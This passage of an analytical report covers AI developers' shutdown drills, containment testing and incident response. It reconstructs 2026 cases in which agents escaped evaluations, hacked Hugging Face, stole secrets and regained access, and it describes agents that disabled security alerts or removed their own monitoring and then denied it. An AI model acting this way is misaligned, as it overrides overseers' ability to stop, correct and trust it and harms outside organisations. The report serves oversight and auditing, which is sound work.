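Researchers have also used exercises to study much more extreme events. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, describes a series that RAND ran on the aftermath of artificial general intelligence, using a scenario in which robots revolt. This is far from what a developer's night shift would normally handle, but RAND published an after-action report, which the developers have not done for their own exercises.

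According to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, Axios reported in October 2026 that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through what might follow a catastrophe. The scenarios included a swarm of agents escaping from an internal test environment and a cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access, power or water. Several people in the industry told Axios that they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

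Much of this appears to be political planning. The Axios report, reprinted as Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), says the work focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The companies want to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. Preparing for that is understandable, but it provides no evidence about incident response, such as whether a deputy could be reached by phone.

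The two overlap where a response plan requires the company to notify the government. An exercise could reasonably test whether staff would recognise an imminent danger to life and reach the right authority within the 24 hours that California allows. The observer would record when staff made the call and whether the information they gave was correct. How well the company defended its reputation afterwards would be scored separately.

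An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company "conducts preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". The word "discuss" suggests tabletop exercises. The statement includes no dates, scenarios, participants or findings, so it is level 1 evidence that OpenAI holds exercises, and it doesn't show whether any of them covered the decision to stop a model. Anthropic declined to comment.

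Somani and colleagues recommended in 2025 that developers define how staff should escalate an incident and practise the procedure regularly. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, since a tabletop exercise takes a room, a few hours and some preparation. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked incident-response frameworks and playbooks third among the most cost-effective priorities for AI security. The same group left them out of its ten most important priorities, so the experts may value this work more for its low cost than for the protection it provides. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues disclose that some of them work for companies that sell AI security services, and the ranking concerns writing playbooks rather than rehearsing them.

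OpenAI could base a good exercise on its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The company says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in, according to Axios. It could recreate that first alert, using only the information that would have been available at the time, and send it to an engineer who hadn't worked on the incident. If she paused the agents within 30 minutes, OpenAI would have some reason to believe that the earlier warning would have helped. If she dismissed the alert, the better monitoring would have made little difference.

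## Testing shutdown and containment on working systems

An engineer who orders a stop after 20 minutes can pass a full-team exercise even if the order would not have stopped the agents. Testing whether the order works requires a live drill, in which someone sends it to the real systems, or a close copy of them, and measures how the agents respond.

Computer-security standards already rank tests by how much they interrupt normal operations. NIST's control CP-4 requires organisations to test their plans for recovering from a disruption. *CP-4*, a guide by the cyber-risk software company UpGuard, lists methods ranging from checklists and tabletop exercises to parallel tests and full-interrupt tests. In a parallel test, staff run the backup while the main system keeps working. In a full-interrupt test, they switch off the main system to see whether the backup takes over. UpGuard interprets the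 control to mean that a supplier that can produce a plan but no test records hasn't met the requirement.

### Four drills

An AI developer can work up to a full interruption in four drills. A mistake does more damage in each successive drill, so engineers should fix the problems they find in one before starting the next.

The easiest drill stops one job in a test copy of the system. Nobody depends on the test copy, so engineers can stop the job at the worst moment, such as halfway through saving a file, and see what breaks. This is a good way to find a shutdown switch that doesn't work at all, but it is likely to miss forgotten copies of a model, because whoever built the test system probably forgot them too.

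Engineers can then stop one group of internal agents doing real work, perhaps 50 of the invented company's 1,000. These agents hold valid passwords and have started programs on other machines, and the company's scheduling software may restart the agents.

A third drill shuts down the public service in one region while customers there switch to another. When a server in an online service stops responding, software usually starts a replacement automatically. During a shutdown, that software can restart the model while people are trying to stop it. The diverted customers could also overload the other regions.

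Full withdrawal removes the model everywhere, including from cloud partners. Few companies would want to test this on a model that thousands of businesses use, but there are two times when a test would barely affect customers. Just before a launch, the model is already installed and no customer depends on it yet. When the company retires an old model, it has to remove every copy anyway, so it can use the emergency procedure for the final removal and then search for any copies it missed. The company would learn little about side effects from these tests, but it would test the removal procedure at full scale.

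Engineers should take the same six measurements in every drill.

| Measurement | One job in a copy | One internal agent group | One public region | Full withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | From the order to the last model output | From the order to the last action by an agent or a program it started | From the order to the last answer from the region | From the order to the last answer from anywhere |
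| Share of copies stopped | The job and its helper programs | Agents stopped, divided by agents in the network records | Engines refusing requests, divided by engines running in the region | Copies stopped, divided by copies in the company's and partners' records |
| Jobs that restart | After the copy reboots | Over 24 hours, including overnight schedules | Replacement servers that load the model | Any region or partner where the model returns |
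| Credentials still valid | The job's own password | Every password and key the agents had | Keys linking the region to other systems | Cloud partners' keys |
| Harm to users | None expected | Staff hours and work lost | Failed requests, and delays in other regions | Length of each customer's outage |
| Time to restore | Until the job resumes from saved work | Until the agents do useful work again | Until the region handles normal traffic | Until the last customer has service |

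Time to restore affects safety as well as business, because an engineer who knows that a false alarm will mean losing an hour of work is more likely to order a stop than one who expects to lose two days.

Suppose the invented company stops a group of busy agents one night. Its inventory lists 50, and the dashboard shows all 50 stopped after three minutes. But network records show that 52 agents were working in the group, so the order reached only 96% of them. An hour after the stop, a tester tries the passwords of the 50 listed agents, and seven still work. At 04:00, a scheduled job restarts four of the stopped agents. The claim about execution passes because every targeted agent stopped within five minutes. The claims about coverage and staying stopped both fail, which a report giving only the three-minute stop time would not show.

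### Failure testing in online services

Large online services have deliberately caused failures in their own systems for more than a decade. Netflix's Chaos Monkey program switches off servers at random during working hours, when engineers are available to respond. Netflix later added exercises called Chaos Kong, which simulate the loss of a whole region of Amazon's cloud. In September 2015, part of Amazon's cloud failed in one region. Netflix reported in *Chaos Engineering Upgraded* (2015) that its service there suffered only briefly, and it credited the exercises. This is the company's own explanation, and nobody can test it by rerunning the outage without the exercises. Still, few AI developers could point to a real emergency that closely resembled one of their drills.

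*Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes a test at Google that caused an outage. Engineers blocked access to one of about a hundred databases to find hidden dependencies on it. Within minutes, other teams reported that people inside and outside the company could not use important systems. The engineers called off the test and tried to reverse the change, but the reversal failed. They restored access within an hour by another method they had already tested. Afterwards they found that nobody had tried the reversal procedure in a test environment, and Google began to require such trials before large tests.

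Google's test did more damage than its engineers intended and revealed two faults that nobody had known about. An AI developer can copy the method by predicting the result, starting small, deciding in advance what would end the drill, and proving, before taking the service down, that it can be restored. In its regional drill, the invented company might stop if a request from either hospital failed or if the error rate in another region rose above 2%.

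Netflix wanted its service to survive the loss of a server, but a shutdown drill passes only if the model stays down. Software that replaces a failed server within a minute, which helps Netflix pass its test, could therefore make an AI developer fail by bringing the model back up.

### A stop the model cannot undo

The simplest way to stop an agent is to tell it to stop. This is fine for routine use, but it fails if the agent ignores the instruction or never reads it. Ending the agent's program is better, unless the agent can edit the program or start another. A more reliable method is to shut off something the agent needs and cannot change, such as the engine that produces its output or its network connection.

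An agent can interfere with a safeguard during ordinary work, without trying to escape. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* describes two cases from early October, both during programming tasks inside OpenAI. One agent turned off alerts to the security team. Another removed its own monitoring module and then denied doing so. According to OpenAI, both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, but took ordinary programming instructions as permission to weaken them. If agents routinely edit a company's code, their normal work puts any shutdown mechanism they can edit at risk.

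An auditor can check whether agents could interfere with a shutdown by comparing two lists. One covers every system the agents can change, and the other covers every system the shutdown relies on, including the alerts, inventory, logs and administrator passwords. Any system on both lists is a fault, and the company should fix it before spending money on a drill. Testers can then run a stand-in program that ignores requests to stop and tries to restart. A shutdown that depends on the program's cooperation will fail this test, and testers don't have to persuade a real model to misbehave.

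OpenAI's Control Room meets part of this standard because it blocks output at the engine. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that when OpenAI announced the system, only the engines for frontier research blocked all requests if Control Room failed, and that the company planned to extend this to other research within days. Engineers could test this by cutting a small group of engines off from Control Room and timing how long they keep answering requests. The article also reports that OpenAI constantly checks for models running outside the system. A tester could start a harmless, unregistered job and measure how long the check takes to find it.

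Raj reports that OpenAI requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. If a job's safety case relies on Control Room, it should include the results of these drills.

Keeping models away from the shutdown mechanism may become harder. OpenAI said in August that it expects models to soon drive most security work, including defence against other models. If agents maintain the shutdown code, it will appear on both of the auditor's lists. The company could require a person to approve every change and engineers to repeat the drill afterwards. That should catch a careless edit, but it might not work if agents propose hundreds of changes a week and the reviewer only has time to read ten.

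The stop also has to work together with the alarm. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that when a model in training reached the internet on 20 September, monitoring caught it within 15 minutes, but the run did not stop automatically as OpenAI had intended, and someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. The monitor would have passed a separate test. A drill with a planted connection could have tested everything from the first request to the end of the run, and might well have exposed the fault. OpenAI has since described an automatic stop for training runs that reach the internet, so outsiders should ask for the log of a drill in which it worked.

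Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* briefly mentions a case in which a kill switch failed to stop a rogue agent and a startup had to pause its testing. The article names neither the startup nor a source, so the case should not count as evidence for or against any company's plan until someone publishes a first-hand account.

### How little a few successes prove

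If a company holds a shutdown drill every month for a year and the stop works all 12 times, the switch's true failure rate could still be higher than its board might expect.

Let *p* be the chance that the stop fails in any one drill. The chance that it works once is 1 − *p*, so the chance that it works 12 times in a row is (1 − *p*)¹². To find the 95% upper bound, look for the failure rate at which a perfect year would happen only 5% of the time:

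(1 − *p*)¹² = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

If a shutdown switch works in all 12 tests in a year, the company can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 22%. The true rate could be close to zero, but a switch that fails one time in five would still have about a 7% chance of passing all 12 tests.

The same method gives the number of successes needed for any bound. For a bound of 1%, the company needs a number *n* that satisfies

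0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

A company can't hold a tenth of a drill, so it needs 299. With monthly drills, that takes almost 25 years.

| Drills without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |

For longer runs with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of drills. If one of 12 drills fails, the bound rises to about 34%, and the company needs 473 drills in total, with no further failures, to bring it down to 1%.

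These figures assume that the drills are independent and that each has the same chance of failure. Real drills often violate both assumptions. Stopping 1,000 agents with one order should not be counted as 1,000 independent trials, because a single broken connection could make the order fail for all of them. A company that holds all 12 of its drills on Tuesday mornings may succeed every time and still miss a fault that appears only when the weekend maintenance job runs. A bound for idle agents also does not apply to busy ones, or to a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

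The assumption about likeness is especially hard for AI developers to justify because their systems change so often. If the invented company installs a new model every two months and counts only drills on the current one, monthly drills give it two results per model and a bound of 78%. It can reasonably carry over some older results if the stop mechanism works outside the model and has not changed. Doing so is much harder to justify if the stop depends on how the model responds, since the new model may respond differently.

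Automation makes it easier to run many tests. Software could stop one randomly chosen low-priority job each day and check that it stays stopped, which would produce 299 results in about ten months. These results would support a narrow claim about stopping single jobs. The company would still need larger drills to test whether the order reaches 1,000 agents at once, and those will always be few. A sensible report would list the two kinds of test separately and calculate a bound for each.

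Engineers can also learn more from a small number of drills by recording how long each stop takes, not just whether it passes. If 12 stops all take between two and three minutes against a limit of five, the company has some margin. It would have almost none if one had taken four minutes and fifty seconds. Even with 12 fast stops, if the drills are alike, the next stop has a 1 in 13 chance of being slower than all of them.

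A perfect record can also mean that the drills were too easy. UpGuard advises customers to be suspicious of several years of test reports with no findings. If the invented company keeps passing its drills, it should hold the next one at night, on busy agents, with one administrator account unavailable.

### Checking the walls of the sandbox

Developers test containment to find out whether a model could escape, whereas they run shutdown drills on the assumption that something has already gone wrong. They can look for weak points in containment with configuration checks, planted signals and adversarial testing, each of which can miss faults that another would find.

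In a configuration check, software compares the system's actual settings with the intended ones. It might list every outside address the agents can contact and every privilege they hold, then report any difference from an approved list. The check can run every hour and quickly finds an engineer's temporary exception that nobody removed. But it cannot find a weakness in a connection the company approved. After the July break-in, OpenAI cut many of its research environment's outside connections and kept some for measurement, logging and authentication. A configuration check would have passed those remaining connections even if the services behind them had flaws.

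Testers can check a monitor by planting signals for it to detect. They make a harmless connection to a forbidden address, or leave a fake password where no agent should look, and measure how long the monitor takes to raise an alert. In March, the invented company's monitor missed 2 of 20 planted connections, a failure rate of 10%, and the calculation used for drills gives a 95% upper bound of about 28%. The company would need many more tests to show that repairs had brought the rate below 1%, but it can run them without interrupting anyone's work.

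A developer can also replay a recorded incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI ran its expanded monitoring on the recorded activity from July. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. This is useful evidence, because a monitor that still missed the July attack would be inadequate. However, a new attack would be a harder test, because OpenAI had studied the July attack before the replay and agents in a recording can't change their behaviour when someone responds.

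Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that OpenAI went beyond replays and also tested its monitors on simulated incidents. In some of these, advanced agents tried to evade or disable the monitors. To judge those tests, an auditor would want to know how many attempts the agents made and how many succeeded.

### Models that attack their own containment

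In adversarial testing, testers try to break out of containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes using the company's strongest models for this. Diario TI reports that teams of agents worked on isolated copies of OpenAI's infrastructure, with access to code and configuration details. Their goals included reaching an outside server and crossing internal security boundaries.

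OpenAI groups the attackers' findings under escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one" of the services that still had outside connections, and these vulnerabilities gave them limited internet access. OpenAI then installed patches, tightened its network restrictions and reported the flaws to the vendors.

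The results are level 4 evidence that OpenAI's containment had serious weaknesses before the repairs. They also give good reason to trust the testing, since a company that wanted a flattering result would probably not have published this one. How well the repaired system works is less clear. Diario TI reports that outside evaluators cautioned that they had not verified all the fixes. The most useful next test would have new agents attack the repaired system with the same help and at least as much computing power.

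Giving the attackers code and configuration details makes the test stricter, because an agent in an ordinary training run would normally start with less information. Using an isolated copy is sensible because an agent that escapes from it reaches another closed environment instead of the internet. But the copy has to match the real system. If an engineer opens a connection in the real cluster and not in the copy, the attackers won't find it. The configuration check can catch such differences by comparing the two every day.

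OpenAI said in its November account that its strongest models now make these attacks continuously. Clubic reports that the company also requires a simulated attack before each frontier training run. Continuous testing suits a system that engineers change every week, and it removes much of the doubt about whether the results are current. To judge whether the containment holds, though, an outsider would need to know how many attempts there have been since the October repairs, how many succeeded, and how long each weakness went unfixed.

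The 95% bound doesn't carry over easily to these attacks, because attackers learn from one another and may all be missing the same flaw. Once a single agent discovers it, every one of them could escape, so 299 failed attempts don't establish that the next has less than a 1% chance of success. Failed attempts are therefore better evidence of how much effort an escape takes than of how likely it is. A developer might report that attackers used a given amount of computing power over four weeks without getting out, and compare this with what a model could use during a training run.

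OpenAI tests its sandbox by attacking it with the strongest models it has, but the sandbox must hold a model that is still in training and may end up stronger. The company could repeat the attack with saved versions of the new model as training proceeds, and stop the run if one succeeds. This would reduce the risk, but a dangerous model might still escape between tests. OpenAI says it combines sandboxing with monitoring and other protections, which is the right approach because testing can find flaws but can't prove that none remain.

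Other developers have described tests that overlap with OpenAI's. The closest are Anthropic's simulated attacks on its monitoring and METR's three weeks of attempts to defeat that monitoring, which produced failure counts that outsiders could use. Anthropic also cut internet access for all its internal evaluations in October, according to Clubic, but this changed its containment without testing it. Kumari describes automated tests and specialist red teams at Google DeepMind, and an Anthropic paper from November that criticises tests based on a single prompt. These concern what a model will say or help a user do. A model could refuse every dangerous request in such a test and still escape a badly built sandbox, so a board member at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta should ask specifically for the results of containment tests.

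### Whether live drills are worth the cost

A drill is worth holding if the harm it prevents exceeds what it costs. Suppose a drill has a 10% chance of finding a fault that would make a real stop fail, there is a 5% chance that the company will need the stop before anyone would otherwise find the fault, and a failed stop would cost $100 million. The expected benefit is

0.10 × 0.05 × $100 million = $500,000.

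Stopping 50 internal agents for an hour might cost the hypothetical company $20,000 in lost work, so it should run this test often. Taking down one public region might cost $300,000, which is still worthwhile, though not by much. Withdrawing the model from every customer might cost $5 million, ten times the expected benefit, so the company should test full withdrawal only before launches and at retirements. It should test more often if a failed stop could cause billions of dollars in damage or kill people. But most of the people who would bear that harm don't pay for the drills, so a company left to itself will tend to run too few.

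The calculation also overstates the value of repeating a drill. The chance of finding a problem may be well above 10% in the first drill of a new kind and almost zero by the twentieth identical one. The money for the twentieth would usually be better spent on a harder drill.

Drills can themselves cause harm, as Google found, and a company that serves hospitals can't experiment on them. It should agree on a drill window with the hospitals, move them to the backup before the drill and test the backup separately. This makes the drill less realistic, but discovering that the backup fails during an outage that endangers patients would be far worse.

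Continuous testing also takes ongoing resources. OpenAI said its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce output, and that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Business Standard describes the computing power used for red-teaming as vast. A smaller developer may be unable to match this, but it can still check configurations, plant signals and stop one random job each night.

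Skipping drills can also disrupt work. After the September escape, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. A drill might not have prevented the escape, and OpenAI might have paused even if the automatic stop had worked. But a test with a planted connection takes minutes, and finding the broken stop that way would have interrupted at most one training run.

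## Judging a plan by how real incidents were handled

A real incident tests a plan under conditions that no drill can fully copy. When OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September, for example, nobody had picked a convenient time or warned the staff. But an announcement that a company "detected and stopped" an incident may leave out most of what an auditor needs. Staff may have noticed the incident several times before anyone acted, or the attack may have ended without the company stopping it.

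### Seven questions about an incident

An auditor can reconstruct the response by asking the same seven questions about each incident.

| Question | What to ask for | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| When did it begin? | The log of the first action outside the model's limits | Detection |
| Who noticed, and when? | Every alert, including those that staff dismissed | Detection |
| Who decided what to do? | A job title, a time and the reasons, even if the decision was to carry on | Authority |
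| What did they stop? | The time of the order and of the last action by a targeted agent | Execution |
| What kept running? | Network records, and a list of surviving copies, accounts and passwords | Coverage and staying stopped |
| When did they tell outsiders? | The first message to each victim, authority and customer | Notification |
| What changed before work resumed? | The repairs, and the test that showed they worked | Restart |

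The auditor then marks each claim in the plan as supported, refuted or untested. Most incidents leave some claims untested. For example, if a company discovers an intrusion two months after it ended, the delay counts against its monitoring, but the incident provides no evidence about the shutdown switch because there was nothing left to stop.

The reconstruction should also include decisions to do nothing. A company may begin its account with the alert it acted on, although the auditor would learn more from an earlier alert that somebody dismissed.

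### When OpenAI detected the Hugging Face attack

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. They escaped through weaknesses in OpenAI's internal package service.

Published accounts give different start dates for the attack, apparently because they describe different stages of it. Fortune (2026) dates the hack to 9 July, and Hugging Face's own timeline starts that day, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face's co-founder, Thomas Wolf, dates the intrusion to 11–13 July in The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. The agents took over an application belonging to a customer of another cloud company on 9 July and first got into Hugging Face's own servers on 11 July.

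The dates for detection differ more, because people noticed different things at different times.

| Date | Who noticed | What they noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not know about it |
| 27 June | On-call staff at OpenAI, after an alert | Agents in a test scanning the internal network and using the package service to communicate | Staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
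| 5 July | OpenAI's responders, after an outage | Agents had gained administrator control of the package service | Engineers rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| Around 13 July | Hugging Face | An intrusion by AI agents of unknown origin | Hugging Face contained it and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Unusual requests involving the package service's accounts | Responders began stopping the tests that evening |
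| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face together | They were investigating the same attack | OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July |

In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is true of the activity on OpenAI's own network on 19 July, but not of the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. OpenAI connected the two on 20 July, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. The Straits Times' sources said OpenAI had taken about a week to notice, apparently counting from the end of the attack to 20 July.

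The accounts still differ on when the two companies first communicated about the hack. Wolf and other sources said it was on or around 20 July, whereas OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. Both can be right. OpenAI wrote on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the unknown attacker had touched its data, and Wolf and the others may have counted only the later conversation about who the attacker was. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the news report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when asked to describe them.

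The right date therefore depends on the claim. If OpenAI had claimed that it would notice agents reaching the internet from this test, the delay would be eleven and a half days, from just after midnight UTC on 8 July, when they first did so after the rebuild, to the alert on 19 July. If it had claimed that it would notice its agents attacking another company, the delay would be about nine days, from 11 to 20 July.

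The result is much better for a claim about agents misusing internal systems. OpenAI's monitoring quickly raised an alert on 27 June, the day after agents first obtained administrator rights over the package service, and the people who received the alert let the test continue.

### From the alert to the stop

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The two failures need different remedies. A better monitor would help with the missed warnings, but on 27 June staff had seen the warning, traced it to the test and understood roughly what the agents were doing. OpenAI has not explained in detail why staff let the test run. A plausible reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to hack things, so a network scan may have looked like the test working as intended.

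OpenAI's later 30-minute rule would probably have changed that decision. The alert was real, so staff could not have shown it to be false, and they would have had to pause the test. But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and somebody who thought the scan was normal might have rated the alert less severe. The more specific triggers that OpenAI is developing should make that less likely.

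If OpenAI had stopped the agents at the end of 10 July, it would have prevented about 72% of the attack's reconstructed actions, including the entry into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. According to noze, 3,779 of them came on the first day and 1,135 on the second, which leaves about 12,700 from 11 July onward.

The response on 5 July began well. Responders took the package service offline the same day, revoked the agents' credentials, and had a rebuilt service running about five and a half hours after they opened the incident. Early attempts to reach outside addresses through the new service failed, so a quick check on 6 July would have been reassuring. But testing resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents were back on the internet by another route. This refutes the restart claim. The engineers had blocked the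 route they knew about, but they do not seem to have had agents attack the repaired service before testing resumed.

On 19 July, responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert at 12:03. At 14:43, the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's storage, including credentials for sensors belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. An agent solved its assigned challenge three minutes before the stop began. Pausing the tests within 30 minutes of the alert would have stopped them more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

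OpenAI's timeline records when responders began stopping the tests but not when the last agent took its last action, so an auditor cannot calculate the full response time from it. It does show how much cleanup remained. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. One account, created on the afternoon of the 19th, was not removed until more than seven hours after the stop began.

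On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping all the earlier agents would not have prevented this. A claim that agents stay stopped should therefore cover the files, keys and accounts they leave behind, as well as the programs themselves.

Coverage also failed. OpenAI found the overlooked version of the research model on 29 July, and it says it stopped training and running models derived from the research model on 25 July, six days after the alert.

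### Whether anyone stopped the attack

Outside researchers examined the agents' behaviour for OpenAI, working at its premises for six days on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

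They also found that many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and they could not establish why. Two batches that started at different times both cut off at that point. OpenAI does not describe anyone ordering the agents to stop, and the runs may have reached a limit, but an auditor who saw only a graph of falling activity might conclude that someone at OpenAI had stopped them. Hugging Face's security team ended the activity on its own systems. OpenAI therefore deserves no credit for stopping this attack, although it can claim some for stopping the later activity on its own network.

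The limited damage could also lead an auditor to overrate the response. According to an account quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the agents read only five customer datasets, whose names suggested a connection to the tests. The harm was small for such a deep break-in, but the response had little to do with that. The agents were trying to pass a test, so they looked for material about it. With the same access and a different aim, they could have done much more harm in those nine days.

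Wijk and colleagues looked mostly at the period from 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were outside their scope. The times for the 19 July response therefore come from OpenAI alone, which makes them level 4 evidence on the six-level scale. Most of the results count against the plan, but OpenAI did have the means to stop an evaluation and used them widely once it understood what had happened. It also blocked the test from launching again and kept it disabled. The incident shows that OpenAI could not, in July, notice an escape promptly, stop every related model at the first attempt, or tell when it was safe to restart.

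### Notification

Hugging Face could not warn OpenAI because it did not know whose agents were attacking. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and did not know which model the attacker had used. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, about a day after its alert. Whether that was quick depends on whether the delay is measured from the alert or from the intrusion nine days earlier. OpenAI also communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*.

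The agents moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious one would page somebody within minutes on any day. This suggests that its weekend cover had been too slow. Its responders also lost time when the safety filters on commercial AI models blocked requests to analyse the attack logs, because the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The responders switched to an open model on their own machines. An incident-response plan that relies on AI for analysis should include a test of whether the chosen model will analyse attack logs.

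### September, Medicare and Anthropic's evaluations

OpenAI's incidents in July and on 20 September can be roughly compared. In July, OpenAI took eleven and a half days to act on agents that had reached the internet. In September, its monitoring detected within 15 minutes that a model had done the same. The incidents differ in other ways, but such a large improvement is hard to attribute to luck.

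The stop improved less. If the 30-minute rule applied to that alert, the staff who ended the run by hand missed the deadline by about two hours, perhaps because they expected the automatic stop to have worked. A plan with an automatic stop should therefore require the person on call to confirm that the run has stopped. The incident supports the claim about detection, refutes the claim that the stop would execute automatically, and shows that staff could stop the run by hand.

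The 11-day pause that followed is decent evidence that the company will give up a lot to investigate a problem, but like the pauses in August, it is little evidence that the company acts quickly.

In June, one of OpenAI's agents accessed an Australian Medicare portal. OpenAI learned of this in August, and reports of it appeared in September. That delay of one to three months counts heavily against OpenAI's monitoring at the time. The access had presumably ended by August, so the case gives no evidence for or against the shutdown claims. An auditor would want to know what led to the discovery. If a routine check found the access, the same check could be run more often. If somebody came across it by chance, there may be other incidents that nobody has found.

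Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The evaluations dated back to April, so the public learned of the earliest breach three to four months later. That delay combines the time Anthropic took to notice with the time it took to investigate and publish. The plan needs a separate deadline for each, because slow detection and slow disclosure are different problems. To tell them apart, the auditor should ask for the date of the first internal message that mentions each breach.

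These breaches and the Hugging Face attack show that more than one company had this weakness. Both developers gave models hacking tasks in environments that were less isolated than intended. For any developer that runs such tests, "our evaluation agents cannot reach real systems" should be one of the first claims that someone tries to disprove.

### Withdrawing a public model

Developers have also taken public models away from customers, which is closer to what many people imagine when they hear "kill switch".

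In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 under US export controls. The suspension is evidence that it can withdraw a frontier model from all its customers, including businesses that would rather keep it. But Anthropic could not exclude only foreign nationals, so a plan that relied on restricting the models to one group of people at short notice would have failed.

The suspension covered all customers, but it was not the same as a shutdown, because a company can withdraw access without stopping its own staff and internal agents from using a model or deleting any copies. To measure how quickly access was suspended, an auditor would need the time when the directive reached Anthropic and the time when either model last answered a customer, including customers who used it through a cloud partner. The government had also detected the problem and largely decided what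 to do. Anthropic's staff were acting on a legal order, so they had less to decide than an engineer responding to an ambiguous alert.

The models had not malfunctioned, so nobody had to repair them and prove the repair worked before restoring access. The case is therefore evidence that Anthropic can bring a model back into service, but it doesn't indicate whether Anthropic would wait long enough after a dangerous failure.

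In a milder incident in April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. By OpenAI's account, it completed the release on Friday, 25 April, and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

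It was sensible to change the instructions first, as a quick but partial fix, and then carry out the slower, more thorough rollback. Engineers spread the rollback over a day to keep the service stable, so they may have been able to finish it in less than 24 hours. But the incident provides no evidence of a faster rollback, so a plan that promises a full one within an hour would need a drill to support it.

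OpenAI also acknowledged that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the model anyway because its other measurements looked good. As on 27 June 2026, the people responsible had a warning and decided it was not enough reason to stop. The two cases involve very different dangers and are too few to establish a habit, but they are a reason to test OpenAI's decisions at least as rigorously as its monitors.

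### Comparing the delays

| Stage | Incident | Measured from and to | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Hugging Face | Internet access after the rebuild to the alert of 19 July | 11.5 days |
| Noticing | 20 September | Internet access to alert | Within 15 minutes |
| Noticing | Medicare portal | Access to OpenAI learning of it | 1–3 months |
| Noticing | GPT-4o | Completed release to the conclusion that it was faulty | About 2 days |
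| Stopping | Hugging Face | Alert of 19 July to the start of the stop | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Stopping | Hugging Face | Alert of 19 July to the shutdown of the last known version | 10 days |
| Stopping | 20 September | Alert to manual stop | About 2.5 hours |
| Stopping | GPT-4o | Start to end of the rollback | About 24 hours |
| Telling outsiders | Hugging Face | Entry into its servers to OpenAI telling the company | About 9 days |
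| Telling outsiders | Anthropic's evaluations | Earliest evaluations to public disclosure | 3–4 months |
| Resuming | Package service | Incident opened on 5 July to renewed testing | 2 days |
| Resuming | 20 September | Length of the pause | 11 days |
| Resuming | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Suspension to restored access | Less than a month |

How long it takes to notice an incident varies far more than how long it takes to stop a particular run. In September, OpenAI had an alarm for the event that occurred, and it went off within minutes. Events that nobody had thought to look for could go unnoticed for weeks or months. A developer that wants to respond faster should probably start by looking for events that its alarms don't cover.

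A long delay before resuming work is not in itself a failure. OpenAI had the shortest delay in the table and the worst result. It resumed testing after two days in July and lost control of its agents again almost immediately. This case is a reason for boards to be cautious about rewarding staff for restoring work quickly.

### How far to trust an incident

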